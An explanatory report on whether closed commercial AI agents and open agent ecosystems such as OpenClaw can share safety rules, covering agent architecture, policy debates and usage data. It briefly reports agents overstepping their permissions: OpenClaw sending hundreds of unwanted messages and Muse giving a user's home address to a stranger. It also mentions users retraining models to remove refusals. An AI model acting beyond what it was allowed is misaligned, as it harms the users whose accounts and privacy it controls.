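# Whether closed commercial AI agents and open agent ecosystems can coexist under shared safety rules

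## Which parts of an AI agent can be open or closed

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a user's goal, such as booking a trip or fixing a software bug. Some agents are finished commercial products, such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots, which both appeared in September 2026. These run on their makers' servers, and users cannot read or copy their code. Other people build agents from software and models that anyone can download, and the best-known starting point is a free program called OpenClaw. Both kinds now sign in to the same mailboxes, shops and company networks. Whether they can continue to do so under one set of safety rules depends largely on who controls each part of an agent.

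The programmer Peter Steinberger began OpenClaw in November 2025 as a weekend project called "WhatsApp Relay". He writes on the OpenClaw blog that he dropped a later name, Clawd, after Anthropic's lawyers objected. Mijares Torres (2026) reported in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* that he joined OpenAI in February 2026, and that OpenAI's chief executive said the project would move to a foundation with the company's continued support.

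### The parts of an agent

The core of an agent is a loop, which Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) divide into three steps in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government. The model plans how to make progress, acts with the tools it has, and observes the outcome, then repeats the cycle. The model only takes in and produces text or other data. A second program, the harness, turns the model's output into actions and turns the results back into input. The harness can also pause at checkpoints to wait for a person's approval. Reid and colleagues call the software that supplies tools, files and memory the scaffold, but many developers count it as part of the harness.

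freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* describes OpenClaw's harness, a process that runs in the background on the user's computer or on a rented server. WhatsApp, Slack, Signal and other messaging services connect to this process, which passes every incoming message to a model that can take real actions.

Besides the model and harness, an agent uses plug-ins (add-ons, also called connectors or skills, that give it a new tool, data source or set of instructions), standards for connecting to other software, the machine it runs on, and the services it visits. Each of these can be open or closed separately.

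| Part | Open | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Anyone can download the trained parameters and run them | The developer keeps the parameters, and others send requests to its servers or its partners' |
| Harness | Anyone may read, change and redistribute the source code | The company keeps the code and can alter it at will |
| Plug-ins | Anyone can write one and publish it | The company decides which ones its agent accepts |
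| Connection standard | Any maker can follow the published specification without asking | Makers need a contract or a private interface |
| Machine | The user controls it (self-hosting) | The provider controls it |
| Services visited | Any agent acting for an account holder may enter | The operator admits only agents it has approved |

"Open" means something different in each of the first two rows. Open source describes code that people write. OpenClaw's code carries the permissive MIT licence, according to *OpenClaw*, a guide in the AI Bridges newsletter, so a programmer can find the line that makes the harness ask before sending an email, check that it works, and also delete it. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. The weights are billions of numbers produced by training. Anyone who has them can run the model without its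 developer and train it further, including to remove its refusals, but can't tell what the model will do by reading them. Developers who publish weights also often withhold the training data and code, which is why the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the open-source definition, requires the code and detailed information about the data before it counts an AI system as open source. Many models that the press calls open source are only open-weight.

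Plug-ins are easier to share between open and closed agents than models are. UNU's *The Lobster in the Machine* notes that OpenClaw's skills use a portable format that fits the conventions of Claude Code and Cursor, two commercial coding agents. If no skill exists for a job, the user can have the agent draft one. Dots reach more than 4,000 apps through OpenAI's own plug-in collection. The main connection standards, the Model Context Protocol (for linking an agent to tools and data) and Agent2Agent (for handing tasks from one agent to another), are open specifications that commercial products may also use. But these standards only define how to connect, so a shop can follow them fully and still refuse an agent access.

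Whether an agent's software is open or closed also doesn't determine whose machine it runs on. People run OpenClaw on rented servers, while Anthropic's Claude Code, a closed harness, works on files on the customer's own laptop and the model stays with Anthropic. *OpenClaw Enterprise* (Lin, 2026) describes a version for companies that the OpenClaw project announced in September 2026. It lets an organisation replace the harness, the model or the sandbox (the walled-off space where the agent works) with another supplier's or its own private version. A company could therefore start with an entirely open platform and end up with an agent that no outsider can inspect.

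### Four combinations of model and harness

Model and harness matter most for control, and they can combine in four ways.

Muse is a closed product built on a closed model. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), the agent uses Meta's model Muse Spark and runs inside a virtual machine, a sealed-off share of a server, in Meta's cloud. A second agent, the Sentinel, runs on the same machine, and nothing Muse does reaches the internet without the Sentinel's approval. The user gets an audit trail of what Muse has done and plans to do, can let it read mail but not send any, and can disconnect a service at any time. OpenAI's Dots agents have similar safeguards. Users write their own rules for what a dot may do alone, and a separate check runs before it acts, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on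 Dots agents* (2026) reports that users can also look into the dot's computer.

Users can see the actions Muse takes, which is a good deal of visibility for a closed product. They cannot see the code of the agent or of the Sentinel, the check that monitors it, so they have to take Meta's word that the Sentinel catches everything. Meta also plans a version in which only the user holds the encryption key. That would keep Meta out of the user's data, but Meta would still write the software. Users can change the settings Meta offers, but only Meta can change anything else about how Muse works, and it can halt Muse for every user at once.

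When a user runs Anthropic's Claude inside OpenClaw, a closed model sits in an open harness, and the user and Anthropic each control part of the agent. The user can read and rewrite the harness, record everything that passes between it and the model, and shut the process down. The model stays on servers that Anthropic controls. Early in 2026, many people had connected OpenClaw to flat-rate Claude subscriptions and left it running day and night. Anthropic changed a setting on its servers, and OpenClaw and several other outside tools suddenly stopped working, as the Chinese outlet 字母榜 (2026) recounts in *Anthropic刚说免费送Agent额度，结果2小时后就反悔了*. In mid-February Anthropic rewrote its terms to confine subscription logins to its own products, and on 4 April it announced a general ban on third-party agents, citing "outsized strain" on its infrastructure. None of this changed the users' copies of OpenClaw,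 which could still run with OpenAI's or Google's models or with a model on the user's own machine.

No AI company can stop people from running an open-weight model in an open harness. OpenClaw's early 2026 release added support for two such models, Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI and MiMo-V2-Flash from Xiaomi. A user who runs one of them on their own hardware can read all of the agent's code and change every part of the agent, though the weights are as hard for the user to interpret as for anyone else. Moonshot cannot recall a downloaded copy. The OpenClaw Foundation can publish a security fix, but each user has to install it. To stop the agent from outside, someone would have to act on its surroundings, for instance by closing its accounts or blocking its internet connection. But Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion parameters, and few people own a machine that can run it. Most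 would rent it from a hosting company, which can cut a customer off, though the customer can then run the same model through another host.

An open-weight model can also sit inside a closed product. Manus, a commercial agent that appeared in March 2025, ran partly on modified versions of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models and partly on Claude, according to its co-founder Yichao Ji. For the customer, such a product is about as closed as Muse, because the company chooses the model, can swap it overnight and can end the service. But open weights make the company less dependent on its supplier. Alibaba could not have switched off the Qwen models in Manus, whereas Anthropic could have withdrawn Claude.

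These four are hard to rank from closed to open. Anyone can read the harness when Claude runs in OpenClaw, but one company can switch off the model. A product built on Qwen can hide its harness from customers, yet nobody can recall the model. Which is "more open" depends on whether the term refers to being able to inspect, alter or stop the agent, and for safety rules the ability to stop it often matters most. In common usage, an agent is open if its harness is open source, whatever model it uses, and closed if a company runs both model and harness out of users' sight. These labels put Claude in OpenClaw and a self-hosted Kimi in the same class, although an outside company can halt only the first. They also do not divide the industry into separate camps. OpenAI sells Dots, started developing OpenClaw Enterprise before donating it to the foundation, and according to Lin runs OpenClaw agents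 internally with full access to its codebases.

### What a shared safety regime could mean

A shared safety regime consists of standards, laws and means of enforcement that apply to open and closed agents alike. People who favour one may have different ideas about how much should be shared.

The most modest form of shared safety rules is a common set of technical standards. For example, every agent could identify itself to websites in the same way or keep the same kind of record of its actions. Open software can meet such standards, since a harness can produce a log no matter who wrote it. Shared legal duties would go further. A law could make whoever runs an agent responsible for purchases the account holder never approved, with the same terms for Meta and a hobbyist with a laptop. Little such law exists so far. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found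 that most efforts to manage the risks of general-purpose AI were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to turn some practices into legal requirements.

Open and closed agents could share all the same standards and duties and still differ in how often anyone can make them comply. Enforcement requires somebody who can notice a breach and stop it, and Reid and colleagues show how quickly that ability weakens. An organisation that governs every agent in a system can act alone. When several organisations bring their agents into a shared environment, each depends on rules they have all agreed. The open internet has no central authority, and the available controls are beyond the reach of the organisation that deployed the agent. Reid and colleagues focus on where agents meet rather than how they were built, but the same reasoning applies within a single agent. A regulator who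 wants a change in Muse can write to Meta, which can update every copy. For Claude in OpenClaw, the regulator could put pressure on Anthropic, and for Kimi on a rented server, on the host. For Kimi on a private machine, there is only the user, whom the regulator may not be able to find.

### Four tests of coexistence

Here, coexistence means that open and closed agents are both lawful, can reach the same services, remain affordable to run, and meet a comparable safety standard. Each of these conditions has already failed somewhere, and the failures have affected both closed and open agents.

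Users can lose lawful access to a closed model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and within days the US government restricted its export on national security grounds, which cut off users in other countries (Mehta, 2026, *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today*). The model returned worldwide around the end of that month. The restriction worked because the model was on servers controlled by one company. A similar order against an open-weight model could forbid its use but could not retrieve the copies already abroad.

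Amazon's blocking of Meta's Muse assistant is the clearest example of a service refusing an agent access. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, reports that Amazon blocked Muse from shopping on Amazon.com in September 2026, citing security, privacy and transparency, after asking Meta to remove the site from the assistant altogether. TechSpot adds that Amazon accused Muse of failing to identify itself properly and was working to keep out Google's and OpenAI's agents too. Even a very large company's backing evidently does not guarantee an agent access. Open agents face a different barrier, as most organisations' IT departments ban platforms like OpenClaw by default. Lin acknowledges this while announcing a product intended to change their minds.

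Whether people can afford an open agent depends on the price of the model, since OpenClaw itself is free. 字母榜 reports that in June 2026 Anthropic announced a separate monthly credit for subscribers who use Claude through outside agents, then withdrew it two hours later. *Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps*, on the blog Invidious Musings (2026), shows that by July a subscriber who signed in through Pi, an open coding agent, saw a warning that use in a third-party harness "is billed per token", on top of the subscription. The same subscription covered ordinary use in Anthropic's own Claude Code. Anthropic did have a real cost to cover, since an agent that runs continuously uses the model far more than a person typing does. Yet Meta offers Muse free for most needs, and OpenAI has included its always-on agents in the ordinary ChatGPT Plus plan since December 2026, according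 to its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. If companies keep flat prices only for their own products, open agents that depend on closed models will be the expensive choice. Closed products can lose flat prices too, as when Anthropic moved Fable 5 from regular subscriptions to pay-per-use credits in July.

Mijares Torres mentions a user who gave OpenClaw access to iMessage and reported that it "went rogue" and sent hundreds of unwanted messages. The same account includes warnings from security experts, who worried that the agent combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to send messages out. Muse has the same combination. TechSpot reports that it gave a user's home address to a stranger on Facebook Marketplace without permission and invited that person over. These two anecdotes don't show which kind of agent is safer. A fair comparison would need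 the rate of such failures for similar tasks and permissions, and would have to specify whether it covers the model, the harness or the user's setup.

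## Three views on whether open and closed agents can share safety rules

None of the main camps in this debate wants only one kind of agent, but they disagree about where safety rules should apply. Some want to shield open systems from duties that only a large company could carry out. Others want developers to show that a model is safe before they publish its weights. A third group expects capable models to spread whatever lawmakers do, and would regulate what agents do when they reach other people's accounts, shops and networks.

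Most of these arguments were first made about models, and some of their authors barely mention agents. The arguments also apply to agents because the model supplies much of an agent's ability, and because a limit on publishing weights also limits what people can run inside a harness such as OpenClaw.

### Protecting open systems from rules written for closed providers

Many safety duties depend on a company standing between the model and its users. A company that runs a model on its own servers can check who its customers are, watch for misuse and switch the service off if a court orders it. The developer of a downloadable model can do none of this for copies that other people run. A law that demanded these things of every developer would end open release. Lambert and Xu (2026), in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, fear that lawmakers could end it by accident as easily as on purpose.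 The two newsletter writers published their essay in June 2026, a week after the US government barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's most advanced models, and expected more regulation to follow.

Lambert and Xu's case starts with concentrated power. They describe Anthropic and OpenAI as a duopoly that charges monopoly-level prices, and they object that Anthropic made its most advanced model less capable when customers used it to improve someone else's model. They regard open-weight models as the only counterweight for start-ups, universities and larger firms that want an alternative. They compare this with Linux, the free operating system that broke the Windows monopoly and now runs more than 90% of the world's cloud infrastructure. Open-weight models gave OpenClaw users a similar alternative when Anthropic cut off their subscription logins.

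Lambert and Xu add that openness makes software safer. Outsiders can find and fix bugs, engineers can retrain an open-weight model to remove unwanted behaviour such as censorship, and a company that runs a model on its own machines sends no data to the developer. This argument is stronger for a harness, whose code people can read, than for a model. But a researcher with a copy of an open-weight model can test it as often as necessary without the developer's permission, and can repeat the test a year later on the unchanged model.

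The last premise is that restriction moves the use of AI elsewhere instead of ending it. Lambert and Xu expect that if the US limited open models because so many of them come from China, it would push the rest of the world towards the Chinese ones. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026), who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, predicts more generally that when governments restrict access without offering a supervised alternative, they will see less of how AI is used. People will turn to unapproved tools that nobody monitors, countries without their own AI industry will depend more on foreign cloud companies, and demand will shift to suppliers outside Western regulation.

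Government restrictions on open weights would affect poorer countries most. Gomes cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the specialised chips that AI models need, and an estimate that the US holds roughly three-quarters of the computing power in the world's AI clusters. A ministry in most other countries cannot train a leading model. It can download a smaller one and adapt it to local languages and laws on ordinary servers, or it can send its data to a foreign provider. Under such restrictions, it could only use the foreign provider.

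Gomes cites two examples as evidence that people evade restrictions. A network smuggled at least $160 million worth of export-controlled Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, and in a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner, 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using public AI tools their employer had prohibited. Both examples show that demand continues after a ban. But one concerns hardware and the other concerns workplace rules, so neither shows how much use would move, or where to, if a government restricted open weights. The value of the smuggled chips also doesn't show how many more the controls kept out.

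If all these premises hold, lawmakers should avoid imposing duties that nobody in an open project is there to perform, and should help open systems survive. Lambert and Xu want more support for open source in the US. Gomes wants governments to ask how to make openness safer instead of treating openness itself as the danger.

The comparison with Linux fails, however, when a published model turns out to be dangerous. Linux's maintainers can publish a fix for a flaw, and everyone who installs it is safer. If a model can help plan a cyberattack, its developer can publish a safer version, but the attacker keeps the old one. Having many people examine the model therefore reveals the danger without removing it. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites an estimate from July by the UK government's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models trailed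 the best closed ones by only four to seven months in cyber capabilities. On that estimate, attackers will be able to download a model by next summer that can do whatever the best closed model can do for them today.

Lambert and Xu partly accept this, agreeing that open models which may reach frontier capabilities deserve monitoring, but they propose no threshold or method. Gomes answers that a limit in one country does not stop developers elsewhere from publishing, and that the country loses sight of the users who switch. He allows that access limits can reduce real risks from extreme capabilities, and he does not claim that open-weight models are intrinsically safe or that restrictions always backfire. His argument is a good answer to a ban by a single government, but a weaker one to a rule that many governments adopt together. It also gives no reason why a developer should publish a dangerous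 model, since it shows only that forbidding publication may achieve little.

### Releasing models according to demonstrated safety

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) base their argument in *Beyond the Binary* on the permanence of release, writing that open-weight models come with "no undo button". A developer who discovers a danger after releasing an open model can warn people but cannot withdraw the model, whereas a company can change a closed model the same day. The three authors work at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, and support open release for most models.

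They also argue that the safeguards inside a published model do not last. Users can trick a model into ignoring its safety training or retrain it until it stops refusing, and well-meaning users can weaken the safeguards by accident while adapting a model for a harmless purpose. Licences do little to prevent misuse. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight Llama models, but Chinese researchers reportedly used one for military work, and Meta could not withdraw the model.

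Few outsiders test models for dangerous abilities before release, so Özcan and colleagues also worry that the public might learn that a model had crossed a threshold only after thousands of people had downloaded it. They acknowledge that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but they consider this weak evidence of safety because those models were less capable than the ones about to appear.

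The public also cannot rely on each developer's own caution. In 2025 Anthropic judged that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In the same month DeepSeek updated its open-weight model R1, which scored higher than Opus 4 on a general index of ability, and released it with few constraints. Özcan and colleagues admit that the index did not measure the risks Anthropic had in mind. Both models are now out of date, but the same thing can happen whenever two developers have similar abilities and different standards, and one company's decision to hold a model back does not protect the public if a competitor publishes an equivalent.

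Özcan and colleagues conclude that developers should make each model as open as they can show is safe. For most models nothing would change, and they see no need to withdraw those already in circulation. If a model exceeded a danger threshold but could clearly benefit science, its developer would let only vetted researchers download it, much as UK Biobank, a British store of health data, admits only approved scientists. Other people could use the model in a sandbox, sending it tasks and receiving results without holding the weights. Developers would not publish a model too dangerous for these arrangements.

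Public AI safety institutes would develop the thresholds and tests with specialists in fields such as chemistry and critical infrastructure. A developer could present a safety case, a set of precise claims about a model with the evidence and reasoning for each. Özcan and colleagues want equally capable open and closed models to face equal scrutiny. They worry that under the EU's AI Act, closed models could face rigorous examination while similar open-weight models are released with little oversight. This is nearly the reverse of what Lambert and Xu fear.

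The proposal's effect on an agent would depend on the model it runs. The proposal would not stop anyone from publishing or changing a harness, and OpenClaw users could still connect to a restricted model over the internet, as they do with Claude. Tiers would therefore keep open agents legal but reduce the number of powerful ones that no outside company can halt. Özcan and colleagues would see that reduction as the purpose of the system, while Lambert and Xu would see it as the loss of the only counterweight to two companies.

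The main difficulty is that one country's tiers do not bind another country's developers. Hedlin notes that most of the capable open-weight models, including GLM, Kimi, DeepSeek and Qwen, are Chinese. If Western governments adopted tiers and China did not, Western developers would hold back their strongest models and everyone else would download the Chinese ones. Export controls on software and data have also fared far worse than controls on physical goods, as Sherman (2026) observes in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*. Gomes gives the example of the 1990s, when governments tried to restrict the export of strong encryption and failed because anyone could copy the code.

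Özcan and colleagues ask whether some future models will be too dangerous for any tier, so that most of the world never has access to them. They answer that withholding these models may be the safest course, particularly if governments and safety institutes in many countries agree on it. To someone in Gomes's position, that would let institutions run by other countries decide which tools Brazil may have.

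In reply, people who favour controls distinguish the time before publication from the time after it. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, agrees that developers lose control once they publish weights, but holds that controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Publication is a plausible chokepoint because few organisations can afford to train a model near the frontier, and a regulator would have to deal only with those. Özcan and colleagues would coordinate tests through the international network of safety institutes. They do not promise complete safety and want governments to prepare for the misuse that gets through.

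The strength of their case depends on cooperation that hardly existed when they wrote. They acknowledge that the February 2025 international AI summit in Paris produced no common approach to advanced AI safety, and that neither the US nor the UK signed its declaration. A tiered system among a few countries could still delay the spread of a dangerous ability if developers in those countries were ahead. It would do much less once an equally capable model was on sale or free to download elsewhere.

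### Regulating what agents do and where they act

Other writers doubt that anyone can keep capable models scarce for long. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation based partly on the expectation that highly capable models will stay widely available. They therefore argue that society cannot rely only on alignment (making models behave as their developers intend) or on stopping models from spreading. It also needs defences that still work when someone with a capable model means harm.

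They also believe that AI can affect society only as quickly as people and organisations adapt, which is more slowly than AI itself changes. Narayanan and Kapoor made this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. It compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed life but remained technologies that people could govern. In the 2026 article's example, clinical trials take years even if AI discovers drugs very quickly, so anyone who wants the benefits has to think about how to reform trials. Institutions can limit harm in the same way. A thief's agent still has to get money out of a bank, and the bank's checks apply whether the thief rents a closed model or downloads an open one.

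Kapoor and colleagues consider resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence against AI risks, but they say little about agents in particular. Researchers and officials from thirteen countries who met in Singapore in May 2026 to set priorities for AI safety research covered much of what was missing. They asked for infrastructure outside the agent that would identify it, shape its dealings with others, and detect and remedy any harm it does. If an agent orders a television, for example, the shop needs to know whose agent it is, whether that person allowed the purchase, and whom to contact if something goes wrong, but not whether the harness is open source.

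Work on this is uneven. The group found most agreement on identifying agents through credentials that belong to the agent itself, and saw dealings between organisations coming to depend on standards such as MCP and Agent2Agent. But some popular agents ignore robots.txt, the file that lists pages a website's owner wants automated visitors to avoid. Most tools for spotting harmful behaviour are built into each provider's own system, so a shop that deals with hundreds of different agents cannot rely on them.

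Each party would be responsible for what it controls. An agent's developer would limit what the agent can do by default, the person or company using it would set permissions for each task, and a cloud host would provide an isolated environment to run it in. Anyone who runs an agent in an environment its developer does not control would take on part of the developer's responsibility. This makes the approach workable for open agents, because volunteer projects would be responsible only for what they can deliver.

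NIST, the US standards agency, has begun similar work. Its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* supports industry-led technical standards and open protocols, and aims for agents to work securely for their users and smoothly with other software. CDO Magazine's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative to Advance Secure, Interoperable Adoption* (2026) lists the initiative's main activities as American participation in international standards bodies, development of open-source protocols, and research into agent security and identity. NIST does not write laws, so its standards bind an agent's maker only if a customer, a service or a legislature requires them.

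The argument is that capable models will remain widely available, that much of the harm they do passes through places such as banks, shops and company networks, and that checks there work on any agent. Lawmakers who accept this should write rules about actions, permissions and responsibility, and spend at least as much effort on securing those places as on controlling models.

Some harms don't pass through such a checkpoint, at least in their early stages. A person who asks a self-hosted model to find a flaw in hospital software, or to help design a toxin, doesn't log in to a shop or present a credential. Someone planning a crime would also have good reason to remove the agent's identification. Rules on conduct work best for careless users and honest companies, but the arguments for tiers are mainly about malicious users.

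Other critics doubt there will be enough time. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, an online reply to the 2025 essay, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor understate how much superintelligent AI would change, and that work on alignment and governance is urgent. The institutional slowness that Kapoor and colleagues rely on may also hurt defenders more than attackers. For example, a hospital needs budgets, approvals and staff to replace its old software, while a criminal with a capable agent can act without any of these.

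Kapoor and colleagues want resilience to be part of a broad set of defences that includes alignment, and they expect AI to go on improving quickly. They also plan to test regularly whether agents can carry out open-ended AI research, which would be an early warning that progress was about to speed up. In their first test, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading agents produced. For harms without an obvious checkpoint, the Singapore group recommended adding later ones. A model may help someone design a dangerous virus, but that person still needs materials, and companies that make DNA to order can screen what customers ask for. Similarly, software makers can find and repair flaws faster.

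An agent without identification is easier to deal with, since a service can turn it away or let it do only harmless things. But this gives the service a good deal of power. Amazon gave reasons for blocking Muse, but it also has a commercial interest in how customers reach its shop. Without some limit on the reasons a service may give, large companies could use a rule about conduct to favor agents from people or companies they like.

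### Where the proposals overlap

The authors agree on more than their titles suggest. Gomes accepts safety evaluations before release, including attempts to make a model misbehave, and he supports releasing models in stages. He would also make companies that distribute open-weight models commercially liable for foreseeable harms. These companies would include cloud providers, hosting platforms and firms that help customers retrain models. His example is the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. Under those terms, a volunteer who publishes a harness would be exempt, but a company that sells a service built on it would not.

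Gomes's main proposal is to build checks into AI chips. The chips would keep signed records of large training runs and periodically report that they still follow the rules. Models at about the level of today's frontier would run only on approved installations, to prevent unauthorised copying. Gomes presents this as a way to keep models open, but people could no longer download these models and run them at will. For the most capable models, his proposal is close to the restricted tiers that Özcan and colleagues recommend.

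He acknowledges that chips without such checks would stay in use for years, and that a government could use the same controls to watch legitimate research or to favour one company over another. He would therefore require several parties to approve any shutdown, keep public records of each decision, and let the rules expire unless lawmakers renewed them.

Özcan and colleagues devote a large part of their recommendations to resilience. They call for national teams to monitor AI incidents, training for people who run critical infrastructure, and closer oversight of laboratory equipment and materials. The Singapore group wants developers to find out, before they release weights, what a model could do if someone retrained it for harm. Several writers also hope to improve the safety of open models without restricting them. Hedlin wants the US to make safer open-weight models a national priority,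 and the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a legal safe harbour for them.

None of these proposals would stop people from publishing an open harness, and all of them would allow most of today's open-weight models. The remaining conflict is over who must prove what about the few most capable models. Özcan and colleagues would require the developer to show that release is safe, while Lambert and Xu would require the government to show that a restriction would do more good than harm. Kapoor and colleagues would prepare for the model to become available in any case. For everyday agents that shop and send email, the more immediate conflict is over access, because even a lawful open agent is of little use if the services people rely on block it.

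### Five questions of fact

Better evidence on five questions would do much to decide between these positions.

1. How far behind the best closed models will open-weight models remain, and how many people will run agents on them? The Singapore group put the gap at three to twelve months, depending on the ability in question. A short gap favours rules on conduct, since holding models back would buy only a few months in which to prepare. A longer gap favours tiers, because regulators would have more time and fewer releases to examine. If open agents dwindled to a hobby while a few companies served everyone else, the case for protecting them would become stronger.

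2. Do common connection standards let an agent from a small company or a volunteer project compete with one from Meta or OpenAI? If they do, rules on conduct could rest on those standards, and open agents might need little special protection. If large companies follow the standards but keep their most useful connections for their own products or partners, Lambert and Xu have the better argument. The answer matters less for tiers, which concern what a model can do and not whom it can connect to.

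3. When a service refuses an agent, is it responding to the agent's behaviour or to the company behind it? Refusals that follow behaviour would show that services can enforce rules on conduct. Refusals that follow commercial rivalry would support legal protection for open agents and for smaller closed ones. And if services simply cannot tell a safe agent from a dangerous one, that strengthens the case for checking models before release.

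4. Do closed agents cause less harm than open ones when both have the same tasks and permissions, and if so, why? If they do because their providers can monitor use and withdraw a faulty model, that supports tiers. If outsiders find and repair faults in open agents faster than companies do in closed ones, it supports protection. If permissions and setup explain most of the difference, whoever made the agent, lawmakers should concentrate on conduct.

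5. Can anyone enforce a rule against an agent that no company runs? Rules on conduct need somebody to answer for such an agent, whether that is its user, the host that rents out the machine or the service it visits. If those people can identify the agent, keep records and stop it, the same rules can cover both kinds. If only large companies can afford to comply, the rules would drive open agents out without banning them, as Lambert and Xu fear. If nobody can reach a self-hosted agent at all, the last chance to control it comes before its developer publishes the model, which is when Özcan and colleagues want to act.

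## The present mix of open and closed agents and how it may change

Most well-known agent products are closed, yet open-weight models handle much of the traffic that developers send through AI marketplaces. Both can be true because a list of products counts each agent once, while traffic figures reflect how heavily people use each model. "Open" also describes the harness in such a list, but the model in the traffic figures.

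### Thirty agents at the end of 2025

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 leading agents as of 31 December 2025. The researchers gathered 95 candidates by running research queries on AI models, and asked two experts on Chinese AI about omissions. To qualify, an agent had to pursue a broad goal with little supervision, choose its own tools and make changes on a computer. It also had to meet at least one test of significance: 10,000 Google searches, 20,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub, a developer worth at least $1 billion, or a developer on one of several lists of leading AI companies. The public had to be able to use it for general tasks without programming.

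Of the 30 agents, 13 automate work inside businesses, 12 are chat applications with tools, and five mainly operate a browser or a device. Twenty-three are fully closed. The other seven have an open-source harness: Alibaba's MobileAgent, Browser Use, ByteDance's Agent TARS, Google's Gemini CLI, n8n, OpenAI's Codex and WRITER. Four of those seven come from very large companies, so an open harness is often a big firm's product rather than a volunteer project.

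Fewer companies supply the models than build the agents. Nearly all of the 30 agents rely on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. Apart from those three companies, only Chinese developers run their own proprietary models. Nine agents let customers choose between model suppliers, which makes it easier to switch. But a price rise or a fault at one of the three companies could still affect many products at once, including some whose harness anyone can copy.

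The figure of seven out of 30 doesn't measure market share, and the selection rules probably undercount open agents. Agents had to work without programming, which excludes the development kits many people use to build their own. A closed product from a billion-dollar company could qualify with few users, while a small open project needed thousands of searches or stars.

Staufer and colleagues also recorded what developers disclose about safety. They read public documents and did not test the agents. They then gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, and four of the 30 sent substantive comments. Of the 240 safety entries (eight for each agent), 135 were empty. Half the agents had some reference to a general safety framework, but only ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had a published safety report on the agent itself rather than just its model. Developers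 of 25 agents disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and only three agents had documented testing by outsiders. Nine agents had no documented guardrails, and four agents that act on their own had no documented way for the user to stop them.

Disclosure did not depend on whether the harness was open. Claude Code and Manus both have closed harnesses, but Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight entries, while Manus had information in one. Codex has an open harness and its own safety report. The empty entries left customers and regulators with little information for comparing open and closed agents at the end of 2025. An empty entry doesn't mean that an agent is unsafe, because a company may run tests without publishing the results.

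### What usage figures count

Muse, Dots and OpenClaw are missing from those 30 because Muse and Dots appeared about nine months after the cutoff, and OpenClaw was only a few weeks old at the time. Their popularity is hard to compare. Meta and OpenAI can count accounts, though some people open one and never give the agent a task. OpenClaw has no equivalent count because nobody has to register to use it. Its GitHub stars show how many people took an interest, and its downloads include one-time trials and repeat installs by the same person. A better comparison would count the agents of each kind that complete at least one task each week.

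Traffic is easier to measure, at least for models. OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers send requests to models from many companies, publishes rankings. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that eight of its top ten models in August 2026, ranked by tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write), had open weights. Chinese companies built seven of the eight. On 3 August, the Chinese company DeepSeek overtook Google, which had led in weekly requests for 51 weeks. This was the first time an open model had led on that measure.

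These rankings cover only requests that pass through OpenRouter, so they leave out all use of ChatGPT and Muse, and every company that buys access directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Developers who use a marketplace can switch models easily, so they are probably more sensitive to price than most customers. Token counts also overstate the number of people involved, since an agent that runs all night can use more tokens than hundreds of people asking a chatbot for recipes.

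In a survey of developers that Mozilla ran with the research firm SlashData, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has campaigned for open software for decades, but its survey also found that open models reach production, meaning real use by customers or staff, 12 percentage points less often than closed models do.

Developers named infrastructure costs (27%), security, privacy or compliance (26%) and maintenance (24%) as challenges with open models more often than poor performance (17%). The provider of a closed model handles much of the infrastructure, security and maintenance work, but a company that hosts its own agent has to find someone to do it. For a small firm, that may matter more than a few points on a benchmark.

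### How far open-weight models trail

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the general gap in days, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, he found the first publicly available closed model to reach the same score and counted the days between them.

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China's Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

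The length of Kimi's lag depends on the date it is counted from. It was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day every day after that because no better open model appeared. But Moonshot had been selling access since 23 October, according to Willison (2026) in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, and the lag would have been 52 days if counted from then. These figures compare public models, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

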